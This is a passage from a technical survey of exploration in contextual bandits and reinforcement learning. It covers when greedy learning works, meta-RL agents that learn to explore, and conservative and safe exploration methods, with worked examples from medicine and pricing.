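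The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because the result also holds when the linear score is passed through a fixed increasing curve, such as the logistic curve, which turns a score into a probability of success. The treatment with the higher score still has the higher predicted reward, so the same flat surface divides the patients.

### More than two treatments

With three treatments, a patient gets treatment 1 only if it looks better than both others, and there may be no such patients. In the example with +1 and −1, suppose the estimated weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The treatment at 0.6 looks best for the +1 patients and the one at 0.2 looks best for the −1 patients, so nobody gets the one at 0.4. If its true weight is 0.9 and the other two estimates are right, every +1 patient permanently loses 0.3. The problem is wider than this example. Kim and Oh (2024) show in *Local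 Anti-Concentration Class* that the Gibbs distributions, a family that includes independent coin flips, satisfy covariate diversity with two actions but fail the corresponding condition with three or more.

For problems with more treatments or with constant terms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability. The algorithm first assigns each treatment to *m* randomly chosen patients. The proof assumes that every treatment is either clearly best for a varied group of patients or clearly worse than some alternative for everyone. If the estimates start close to the truth and stay there, the algorithm never abandons a good treatment and its regret is logarithmic. The guaranteed probability of this rises with *m* and with the gaps between treatments, and falls with more noise or more treatments. Average regret is still linear because some runs fail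 permanently, so they designed Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and switches to an exploring algorithm if its data are not varied enough.

Giving each treatment to *m* random patients is itself deliberate exploration, unless the hospital already has suitable records. But the number of patients needed doesn't depend on how long the system will run, and the bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially as *m* grows.

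### Small random changes to the contexts

Another group of results needs no symmetry and covers problems in which one action is best nearly all the time. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from the study of running times. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had used it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard tool for optimisation problems, is fast in practice although some inputs make it extremely slow. Slight random changes to the numbers in those inputs make the algorithm fast on average. Kannan and colleagues asked whether slight random changes would also remove the problems that trap a greedy learner.

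In the main model, each action has its own context. A news site, for example, might describe each article by its topic, its length and its fit with the reader's interests. One shared list of weights, β, turns any description into an average reward. In each round, an adversary who has seen everything so far picks the descriptions to make learning as hard as possible. Random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every number in every description, and the greedy algorithm picks the article with the highest predicted reward.

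Kannan and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of the order of √(*Td*)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the algorithm starts with no data. This is possible because the articles share the same weights, so the result of showing any one article gives information about β and therefore about every other article. The noise also ensures that the articles the site shows vary.

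The proof is difficult because the algorithm selects for high predicted rewards, which removes some of this variation. Someone who picks only people taller than two metres ends up with a group of nearly equal height. Similarly, if an article needs an extremely lucky shift to be chosen, the shifts of the chosen articles will all be similar. Kannan and colleagues show that the required shift is seldom so extreme. In most rounds the chosen context keeps a variance of at least about σ²/log *T* in the direction that the selection affects, and the other directions keep their full variance. The error in the weights then falls like 1/√*t*, and losses of that size add up to a total that grows like √*T*.

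The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. When σ is 0.01, the factor 1/σ² is 10,000. If we ignore all other factors, the bound falls below a loss of one per round only after 100 million rounds.

If every action has its own weights, as with the two treatments, small shifts no longer suffice. They ensure that the system learns about a treatment whenever it uses it, but the system may still stop using one of the treatments. When one treatment's predicted reward is 0.5 below the other's and the shifts typically change the comparison by 0.05, the system almost never chooses the worse-looking treatment. Kannan and colleagues therefore give the algorithm a "warm start" of some results on each action. The number needed grows with 1/σ and is larger when an action's weights are small, but it doesn't depend on *T*. With this start, regret is again of the order of √*T*. Kannan and colleagues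 also prove that some warm start is necessary, because with too little initial data, regret in some simple problems is linear with constant probability.

### Matching any other algorithm

Regret that grows as √*T* does not settle whether an exploring algorithm would do much better on the same problem. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that, at least on average, an exploring algorithm could not do much better. The paper keeps the shared weights and the Gaussian shifts but replaces the adversary with a fixed distribution of contexts, and it measures Bayesian regret, which averages over a known distribution of possible weights.

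Their greedy algorithm works in batches of *Y* rounds and uses only results from earlier batches, as many large systems do anyway because data arrive late. If any other algorithm has Bayesian regret *R*(*T*) on a problem, the greedy algorithm's is at most

*Y* · *R*(*T*/*Y*) + a negligible term

The batch length *Y* has to be at least 1/ρ² times some logarithmic factors, where ρ is the standard deviation of the shifts. If the best rival has regret √*T* and *Y* is 100, the bound on the greedy algorithm's regret is 100 × √(*T*/100), or ten times the rival's regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, the greedy algorithm's regret is at most a constant multiple of the rival's, so it grows at the same rate.

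The proof shows that a batch of *Y* rounds of greedy data is at least as informative as one round of any rival's data. Suppose the rival tries a context *x* that the greedy algorithm never chose, but *x* lies exactly halfway between two contexts that it did choose, with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂. Because rewards are linear, the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂ has the right mean for *x*, but it has only half the usual variance. Adding some artificial noise gives it exactly the distribution of a reward from a real trial of *x*. If the contexts in a batch spread out in every direction, some combination of their rewards can simulate a trial of any *x* of moderate length in this way. After *t* rounds, the greedy algorithm therefore has at least as much information as the rival has after *t*/*Y* rounds. It also makes the best immediate use of that information, so on average its choice is at least as good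 as the rival's. The simulation is only a step in the proof, so the real system never has to run it.

Raghavan and colleagues also show that if the shifts are independent across actions and there aren't too many actions, Bayesian regret grows no faster than about *T*^(1/3). Over a million rounds, *T*^(1/3) is 100, compared with 1,000 for √*T*. But if two actions receive the same random shift, every algorithm has regret of at least about √*T* on some problem. The shift leaves the difference between the actions unchanged, so they can be nearly equal in every round, and near-ties are the hardest cases to learn.

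### Why neither model contains the other

Covariate diversity and small random shifts each cover problems that the other doesn't, so neither is just a stronger version of the other. The coin-flip records satisfy covariate diversity although nothing shifts them at random. When every context is a single point away from the origin plus a little noise, a flat surface can put almost all the contexts on one side. The share on the other side shrinks exponentially as the noise gets smaller, and λ₀ shrinks with it. The theorem of Bastani and colleagues is then of little use, but with shared weights, the bound from Kannan and colleagues still applies.

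The models also differ in how much one action reveals about another. In the hospital, results on one treatment reveal nothing about the other, so variation among the patients has to keep both in use. On the news site, every result helps estimate the same weights. Anyone relying on either theorem therefore has to know which kind of system they are running and how varied its users are.

Pricing is closer to the news site, because every sale or refusal gives information about the same demand curve. The seller who got stuck at an uninformative price faced customers who all looked alike. Bastani and colleagues point to later work in which customers' characteristics or demand changed over time, and such variation could be enough to keep a greedy seller learning.

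### Wider classes of contexts

Most of these proofs cover only Gaussian or uniform contexts. Kim and Oh extended them in 2024 with a condition on the probability density *f* of the contexts, which they call local anti-concentration:

‖∇ log *f*(*x*)‖∞ ≤ *L*(‖*x*‖∞), where *L* is a polynomial

The left-hand side is the fastest relative change in the density along any coordinate, so the condition rules out sharp peaks and sudden drops. Gaussian, uniform, exponential, Laplace and Student's *t* distributions satisfy it, as do many others.

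The condition deals with the selection problem that Kannan and colleagues faced. Restricting to the contexts the algorithm picked divides the density by a constant, which subtracts a constant from log *f* and leaves its gradient unchanged. The chosen contexts therefore satisfy the same condition as the full set. Kim and Oh use this to prove that the chosen contexts vary in every direction and that near-ties are rare, which Bastani and colleagues had to assume through a margin condition. Regret then grows only as a power of log *T*, for any number of actions with shared weights. This is consistent with the √*T* lower bound for common shifts, where the difference between two actions can stay fixed, because Kim and Oh require the contexts of all the actions to have a smooth joint density.

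| | Source of variety | Weights | Starting data | Regret grows like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | Contexts roughly symmetric around the origin | Separate, two actions | None | log *T* |
| Kannan and colleagues | Small random shifts to an adversary's contexts | Shared | None | √*T* |
| Kannan and colleagues | The same | Separate | Some for each action | √*T* |
| Raghavan and colleagues | Small shifts, independent across actions | Shared | None, but data arrive in batches | *T*^(1/3), averaged over possible weights |
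| Kim and Oh | Smooth distribution, independent over time | Shared | None | a power of log *T* |

In Kim and Oh's simulations, with 20 numbers per context and 20 or 100 actions, the greedy algorithm had much lower regret over 1,000 rounds than LinUCB or Thompson sampling, but they drew the contexts from distributions that suit the greedy algorithm. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024) tested the algorithm with and without diverse contexts in a simulated bidding problem. It did well when the contexts were diverse, but when they were not, its regret grew linearly and it did about as badly as always bidding zero.

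Other extensions cover records with many numbers, only a few of which matter. Ichikawa, Ito and colleagues (2024) prove in *New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions* that if a greedy algorithm works for one part of a mixed population, it also works for the mixture. A mixture is closer to a real clinic, where some patients may have varied records and others nearly identical ones. Their classes also include discrete distributions and ones that are not symmetric around the origin.

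Lee, Hwang and Oh (2025), in *Lasso Bandit with Compatibility Condition on Optimal Arm*, dropped the extra diversity assumptions and required only that the contexts of the best action be informative enough. In exchange, their algorithm begins with a period of random choices. It outperformed existing methods even in simulations where the contexts of all actions except the best one never changed. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) also avoids diversity assumptions, and assumes only that the system's past actions and results don't influence which contexts arrive.

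All of these results rely on linear or nearly linear rewards, so none of them removes the decoys in Lipschitz problems. In 2026, Banihashem and colleagues described linear contextual bandits as the focus of the most notable positive results for greedy learning.

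## The case that varied training can replace exploration rules

With covariate diversity, a system keeps learning because the people it serves differ. In meta-reinforcement learning, the variety comes from training an agent on many related tasks. An agent rewarded only for its results on these tasks may learn to seek information, because doing so eventually earns more reward.

Suppose an established drug works for 60 per cent of patients, and a new drug works either for everyone or for nobody, with equal odds. A doctor with one patient should choose the established drug, since its chance of working is 60 per cent rather than 50. With ten patients, giving everyone the established drug helps 6 on average. If the doctor instead tries the new drug on the first patient and it works, all ten can take it and benefit. If it fails, the other nine get the established drug, which helps 5.4 of them on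 average. Trying the new drug first therefore helps 7.7 patients on average, so an agent trained to maximise the number of good outcomes across ten patients should learn to do this without an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for trying something uncertain.

Researchers have trained agents this way since about 2016. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes three conditions that the method needs: the task must recur, the agent must remember earlier results, and training must credit an action with rewards that arrive later.

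### Testing the three conditions

In the experiments, the agent faces the same task for a run of episodes called a block. After each episode, a new task has a one-in-*n* chance of replacing the old one, so a block lasts *n* episodes on average. In the simpler problem, an episode is one choice among three slot-machine arms with unknown success rates. In the harder one, a version of the game Frozen Lake, the agent spends each episode walking across a small grid with holes to find the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps taken.

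The agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned it to predict the value of each available action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so it can learn about a new task only from this record.

The agent learned through deep Q-learning, a standard method. For each recorded action, its network learns to predict the reward that followed plus a discounted share of the highest value it predicts for the next step. The discount was 0.9 per episode, so a reward ten episodes away counts for about a third of its size. If an untested arm gives a high reward, the next prediction is high because the record now contains a good arm, and training adds part of that value to the predicted value of trying the arm. After many tasks, untested arms have a high predicted value early in a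 block, so the agent tries them just by picking the action with the highest predicted value.

The scores run from 0 for random choices to 1 for an agent that already knows the best action. In blocks averaging 30 episodes, the agent scored 0.704 on the bandits, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for epsilon-greedy. Rentschler and Roberts expected this, because the two standard rules are designed for long-run performance and leave room for improvement in short blocks. The researchers then removed the conditions one at a time.

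| | Three-armed bandit | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three conditions | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| New task in every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens instead of 1,024 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not tested |
| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

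The agent needs more memory in the gridworld because each episode takes up more of the record. On the bandits, a memory of 256 tokens (the units of text the model reads) worked at least as well as one of 1,024.

The result for tasks that never recur is weaker evidence than it looks. If every episode brings a new task, earlier results are useless and no method can beat random choice on average. Even Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066 in the same test. Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly through total reward, which can be low either because the agent stopped seeking information or because the information had no use.

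The conditions help identify where the method could apply. In a hospital, the recurring task would be choosing a drug for each patient, and the agent's memory would have to hold the results from earlier patients. An assistant that starts every conversation with an empty memory could use what it learns only within that conversation.

### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

Rentschler and Roberts had expected an agent to stop exploring if its training gave it no credit for rewards in later episodes. On the bandits, an agent trained this way learns only to predict each arm's immediate reward and takes the arm with the highest prediction, which is the greedy algorithm. It still did about as well as an agent trained with that credit.

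Rentschler and Roberts call their explanation pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained to predict average rewards doesn't make a random draw the way Thompson sampling does, but its predictions depend on everything in its long, irregular memory. Small differences between records may shift the predictions for poorly known arms almost at random. If these shifts shrink as results accumulate, picking the highest prediction works much like Thompson sampling. As evidence, they report that when they ran the agent repeatedly on the same task with different random records in its memory, its early choices varied widely from run to run and its later choices converged.

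The paper describes the mechanism as empirical and not theoretically established. In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. The paper suggests that this happened because the value of a long sequence of steps is harder to predict, which makes the imitation of Thompson sampling less accurate.

A simpler mechanism could also explain the bandit result. If training has taught the agent that an unknown arm succeeds about half the time, the agent will leave an arm that has succeeded less often than that and try another. Its choices would again vary at first and then converge, without anything like a random draw. The imaginary successes in Zhou and colleagues' algorithm have a similar effect, but here the starting estimate comes from the training tasks.

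*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim about transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers trained transformers to predict the best action from a record of past results, which in theory can lead to Thompson sampling. In these problems, a Thompson sampler would ignore the order of past results. Its action probabilities would also stay the same on average when it simulated future results and added them to the record. The trained transformers failed both tests, even when they performed almost as Thompson sampling would. The study did not include the agent that Rentschler and Roberts built, but its findings mean that matching the performance of Thompson sampling is poor evidence that an agent uses it.

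### Where the trials went

Rentschler and Roberts removed exploration from the agent's objective but not from its training data. They generated all the data by choosing actions uniformly at random, which is epsilon-greedy with ε set to 1. Training used about 33,000 tokens per round, for 400 rounds on the bandits and 1,200 on the gridworld. The totals are roughly 13 million and 39 million tokens, including any repeats.

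In a simulated game, this harms nobody. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as most suitable when researchers can tolerate inefficient data collection and are willing to use more computing power in training so that the agent adapts quickly later. A hospital has no simulator that contains the true effects of an untested drug. It could train the agent on old records, but the agent would then learn about a treatment only if doctors had already tried it.

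In each test, Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's memory with records of random actions before letting it choose its own. They do not say whether these records came from the task being tested. The agent's first choices varied widely, which suggests that the records came from other tasks. If they came from the same task, the random actions had already supplied some of the information that the agent appeared to find for itself.

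The agent then made further trials of its own. Rentschler and Roberts mapped where it spent its time in one gridworld over ten runs. Added together, the squares with holes account for about 9 per cent of steps in episodes 1 to 3, 2 per cent in episodes 4 to 7 and 0.2 per cent from episode 8 onwards. In the standard version of the game, a fall ends the episode. If that rule applied here, each fall took up only one step, so 9 per cent of steps could mean that most of the early episodes ended in a fall.

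The agent always chose the action with the highest predicted value, so it took no deliberately exploratory actions in the epsilon-greedy sense. It still took harmful trial actions, falling into holes until it learned where they were. There was also lasting harm, because in some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. Even in the late episodes on the mapped grid, it spent 73 per cent of its steps on the starting square and the one below it and only 2 per cent on the goal, which was five moves away.

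### Training that discourages exploration

The random training data may have protected this agent from a failure that Norman and Clune (2023) describe in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. They tested RL², an early meta-reinforcement learning method, on bandits whose first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms gave 0 on average across tasks, but the best of them was usually worth finding. Over 100 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In four of five training runs, RL² produced an agent that pulled only the first arm, for a total of exactly 50. When the first arm gave 0 instead, so that trying other arms sacrificed no reward on average, RL² learned to explore and did well.

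Norman and Clune trace the failure to the start of training, when the agent cannot yet use what it discovers. It may find an excellent arm and not go back to it, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then teaches it to avoid exploring, so it never gets the experience it needs to learn to use a discovery. In a maze where most rewards were negative, RL² and another method, VariBAD, learned to spin on the spot in every run.

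This is the greedy learner's trap, but it occurs during training instead of deployment. RL² learns from its own behaviour, so once it stops trying an arm, it gets no more data about that arm. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on random actions, so its data kept covering every arm whatever it preferred, and none of their bandits had an arm with a guaranteed payoff that could draw it away from exploring. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an agent that has to generate its own training data would keep exploring with reward as its only objective.

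Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains two policies. One is trained to earn as much as possible in the current episode. The other is rewarded only when its discoveries help the first do better afterwards. The combined agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then exploits. It earned 127.7 on the bandits with the sure arm. But this brings back a separate policy for exploring, and its training does not discourage it from incurring penalties. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trying a new recipe might endanger people or damage the kitchen, and they suggest adding a safety penalty to the training.

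### Language agents that learn from a failed attempt

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that acts in games and a simulated online shop. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Success on the second attempt counts towards the reward for the first at 60 per cent of its value, and success on the third at 36 per cent. A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn credit.

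They compared LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Both used Qwen3-4B and the same number of attempts per training update. The last column below is calculated from their success rates, assuming the agent stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Task and training | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Failed attempts per 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
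| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% | 138 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% | 115 |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% | 77 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% | 59 |
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% | 171 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% | 150 |

In MineSweeper, the player opens squares on a board with hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the game. LaMer failed on about 56% of first attempts, compared with 48% for the ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent gained little from further attempts, so over three tries LaMer failed less often in total. Someone who gets only one attempt would be better off with the ordinary agent on MineSweeper and in the shop. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with the whole board visible, LaMer's first attempts were no worse.

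The benefits also carried over to new kinds of task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues left two types of chore out of training. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of one type and 50.2 per cent of the other, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for the ordinary agent. LaMer's training took about twice as long, because its attempts have to run one after another.

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later method, goes further in discounting early failures by rewarding the improvement from each attempt to the next. Over three attempts with rewards *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the improvements add up to *R*₁ + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂), which equals *R*₃. In this basic form of the objective, early failures do not lower the agent's total reward, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its first two attempts may be worse than those of other methods. In the same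 online shop, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 66.4 per cent after one attempt to 100 per cent after five.

Designers who drop the exploration rule still decide how much an agent explores, because they choose the reward. Jiang and colleagues got the best results on MineSweeper with a discount of 0.9 rather than 0.6, which gave later attempts more weight. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained models to choose which tools to consult, each at a cost, before answering a question. Models rewarded for the final answer learned different policies from models rewarded step by step. Wu and colleagues prove that step-by-step rewards are safe to use only if every action they favour is also best for the final outcome. A score based only on the latest piece of evidence can fail to meet this condition.

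### Exploration from retrying

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that exploring is pointless unless the agent will get another chance. Its objective, ReMax, scores an agent by the best of several draws from its policy rather than by just one.

In their simplest example, exactly one of two actions pays 1, the other pays 0, and the evidence gives the first action a 75 per cent chance of being the one that pays. With a single draw, the agent should always choose the first action, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two draws, if it chooses the first action with probability *p*, the expected value of the better draw is

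0.75 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + 0.25 × [1 − *p*²]

This is highest at *p* = 0.75, where it is about 0.81. The agent therefore chooses the less promising action a quarter of the time, in case it is the right one.

But the algorithm only looks up predicted values for the extra draws, and it takes just one real action. If that action were a treatment, the patient's chance of getting the right one would be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent, instead of 75 per cent. ReMax adds no bonus to the reward, but like epsilon-greedy, it sometimes makes the agent take actions that look worse. Unlike epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε, it does this less as the uncertainty shrinks.

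In Craftax, a large survival game, an agent trained with ReMax reached 11.87 per cent of the maximum reward. A standard method reached 11.66 to 11.85 per cent with exploration bonuses and about 9.3 per cent without them. Nishimori and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour in such games looked more like random variation than planned information gathering.

*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) proved that ReMax has sublinear regret on bandits with normally distributed rewards. With two draws, and if no two actions have the same average reward, ReMax takes inferior actions about as often in the long run as the Lai–Robbins minimum requires, so it needs as many trials as the best explicit methods. If early results make the best action look very bad, ReMax can go a long time before trying it again.

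### A cost budget while the agent adapts

An agent that learns a new task after deployment makes its early mistakes while in use, so Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to limit harm while they adapt. One test is a grid of 81 squares with 25 hidden obstacles, each of which the agent discovers only by stepping on it. The user sets a limit on obstacle hits per episode. Training rewards the agent for reaching the goal and penalises it when its expected number of hits exceeds the limit.

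On new layouts, with the agent's parameters fixed, rewards rose and collisions fell from one episode to the next. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and agents with larger budgets took more risks and earned more reward. The agent still had to hit some obstacles to learn where they were. Moeini and colleagues caution that their method needs a measurable cost for each action and does not remove the risk from hazards the designers left out of the model. The budget applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it.

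## The case for exploring within safety limits

Moeini and colleagues trained their agents in simulated grids, where exceeding the collision limit hurt nobody. A system that learns from real patients or customers has to stay within its limit from its first decision. Safe exploration aims to guarantee this, and the simplest limit is set relative to the performance of a baseline policy, such as the treatment doctors already use.

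### Saving up for trials

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its present revenue at any time. If the current design earns μ₀ per round on average and the permitted shortfall is α, the company requires that

total expected reward after *t* rounds ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · *t*, for every *t*

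The difference between the two sides is the budget for exploration. Suppose the current design earns 0.5 per round and the permitted shortfall is 10 per cent, so the required total rises by 0.45 each round. Each round with the current design then adds 0.05 to the budget, while a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45. Ninety rounds with the current design add 4.5, which is enough for at most ten trials that earn nothing. After those 100 rounds the company has earned 45, exactly the minimum, instead of the 50 it would have earned with the current design alone.

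Since nobody knows in advance what a trial is worth, the algorithm, Conservative UCB, assumes the worst that the data allow. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB does.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after that action if the proposed action and all the alternatives tried so far were worth only the lower ends of their confidence ranges.
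3. If that budget is zero or more, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

An untried action has a lower end of zero, so its first trial has to wait for nine baseline rounds. Good results raise the lower end, and the algorithm applies the new value to past trials as well as new ones, so later trials use less of the budget. Once an action's lower end reaches 0.3, each past trial of it counts as a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.45. Once the lower end passes 0.45, new trials of that action add to the budget.

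The algorithm must be given the lowest possible reward, the noise level of the results, and the baseline's average reward. A company with years of records would have that average. Wu and colleagues also prove a regret bound of the same order for a version that estimates the average as it runs.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to problems with contexts and linear rewards, where the baseline policy may choose a different action for each customer. Before taking a proposed action, the algorithm calculates the lowest total reward it could have, including that action, under any plausible weights. If that total still meets the requirement, it takes the action. In a test with 100 actions and the tenth-best as the baseline, ordinary linear UCB violated the requirement in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially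 when the requirement was strict, while the conservative version never did.

### What the limit costs

A simpler way to stay within the limit is to use only the baseline until the budget covers everything ordinary UCB could lose, then run UCB freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 for the website. Conservative UCB instead adds about *K*/(αμ₀) to the regret, where *K* is the number of alternatives. With four alternatives and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary UCB has regret of about 2,000. The simpler method raises it to 40,000, and Conservative UCB raises it to 2,080.

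Some extra loss is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the requirement must lose at least on the order of *K*/(αμ₀) on some problem, even if the requirement applies only to the final total. For the contextual version, Kazerouni and colleagues prove that their algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the loss from doing so eventually stops growing.

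For a system with a limited life, the delay may still do more harm than the trials. In the invented hospital with 10,000 patients, the standard dose works for 70 per cent of patients overall, so a 10 per cent limit requires 63 per cent. If the system treated the higher dose as worthless throughout, its 200 trials would have to wait for 1,800 patients on the standard dose. About 360 of those patients carry the gene variant, and keeping them on the worse dose would lose 144 good outcomes, compared with 24 lost in the trials themselves. The real delay would be shorter, because the lower end of the confidence range rises as results come in. But the higher dose works for 66 per cent of patients overall, which is above the required 63 per cent, so trials on a typical mix of patients would need no delay if this were known in advance.

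A system loses little by falling back on a baseline that is close to the best action. In Kazerouni and colleagues' bound, the loss from this caution shrinks as the gap between the baseline and the best action narrows.

### A limit on the total can leave one person badly off

If the 100 rounds are patients, the requirement allows ten of them to receive a treatment that never works, as long as the other 90 get the usual one. The number of failures allowed also keeps growing as more patients get the usual treatment, with no upper limit. After 9,000 such patients, the algorithm could give the next 1,000 a worthless treatment, although poor results would normally make it drop that treatment much sooner. A company can make up for a bad month's revenue with a good month, but a patient who gets a useless treatment gains nothing from the success of earlier patients' treatment.

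*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) therefore applies the limit to each action separately, as Khezeli and Bitar had proposed in 2019. With a baseline of 0.5 and a permitted shortfall of 10 per cent, every action must have an expected reward of at least 0.45. Surplus reward from earlier actions can no longer offset a poor one, so the system must never give a treatment it knows to be worthless.

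It must then learn about other actions without taking any that might fall below 0.45. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data, and counts an action as safe only if it meets the limit under all of them. At first there may be no such action. The algorithm then takes the baseline action with a small random change, like a dose slightly above or below the usual one. The change is small enough to stay within the limit for any weights of the assumed size, and because it is random, the algorithm gets information about every direction. Because rewards are linear, the algorithm can also learn the effects of large changes from small ones near the baseline.

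In one simulation, the baseline was worth 0.5 and the limit was 0.4. The algorithm began with actions worth about 0.475, moved on to better ones and stayed above the limit throughout the 3,000 rounds shown. Its regret grows at the same rate as ordinary linear Thompson sampling's, and it needs these cautious actions only about log *T* times in *T* rounds. But the bound on their number can grow as fast as 1/α⁴, where α is the permitted shortfall, so halving α can multiply the bound by 16.

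The safety limit that Moradipari and colleagues set applies to an action's expected reward, so a treatment that meets it can still injure the person who receives it. Their claim that the limit prevents harm to any single patient is therefore too strong. Suppose a new drug works as often as the old one but kills one patient in a thousand. If death and an ordinary failure both count as zero reward, the drug meets the limit. Moradipari and colleagues also describe a version with a separate safety measure, which could distinguish death from ordinary failure if the system observes that measure after every action.

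### Expanding a set of safe actions

Many treatments have nonlinear effects. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, assume only that similar actions have similar effects. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one action already known to be safe and works outwards to similar ones.

Suppose a doctor is adjusting the frequency of an implanted nerve stimulator. The patient's comfort must stay at 5 or more out of 10, and it can change by at most half a point per hertz. Tests at 20 hertz show a comfort of at least 7.5. That leaves 2.5 points to spare, so every frequency from 15 to 25 hertz must be safe. If tests at 25 hertz then show a comfort of at least 7, the safe range extends another 4 hertz, to 29. The general rule is that a new action *x*′ is safe if some action *x* already in the safe set satisfies

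lower confidence bound at *x* − *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ safety threshold

where *L* is the fastest possible rate of change. Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers actions that might turn out to be the best and actions whose results might extend the set. It tests whichever of these it is most uncertain about, so it explores explicitly but only among actions that it has already established as safe.

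Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never takes an unsafe action and comes close to the best action it can reach. The proof requires a correct starting point, a correct *L*, and limits on the noise and on how complicated the unknown function is. SafeOpt classed 25 hertz as safe, but if comfort could really fall by a full point per hertz, the patient's comfort at that frequency might be only 2.5.

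The best reachable action may also be much worse than the best one overall. If frequencies between 30 and 40 hertz are painful and 50 hertz works best, SafeOpt stops short of 30 and never tries 50. The patient avoids every harmful trial but suffers lasting harm from a worse setting. A cumulative budget could allow a jump to 50 hertz, at the risk of a painful trial. The linear problems that Moradipari and colleagues study have no such gap, because the best action is defined as the best one that meets the limit, and the effects near the baseline are enough to predict its reward.

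*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adapted SafeOpt to robots with several safety requirements, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses that version to tune mobile networks. A later algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best action. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a patient with tetraplegia who had electrodes implanted along the spinal cord to help restore grip. StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes in 564 trials over ten weeks. It never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices were clearly better than the physicians' best.

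This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from trials on a person, but there was only one patient. The method also assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time. The response might well improve during ten weeks of rehabilitation, which could explain some of the later gain. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that *L* may be hard to estimate in practice, and they describe a version that relies only on the statistical model's confidence ranges.

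### When an action changes what comes next

In reinforcement learning, a step can look safe and still lead to a situation from which the baseline cannot recover. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the main difference from bandits. For example, a robot may turn into a narrow corridor without hitting anything, but its usual cautious driving may be unable to get it out without a collision. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget either, because the baseline now starts from a worse position than if the robot had followed it all along.

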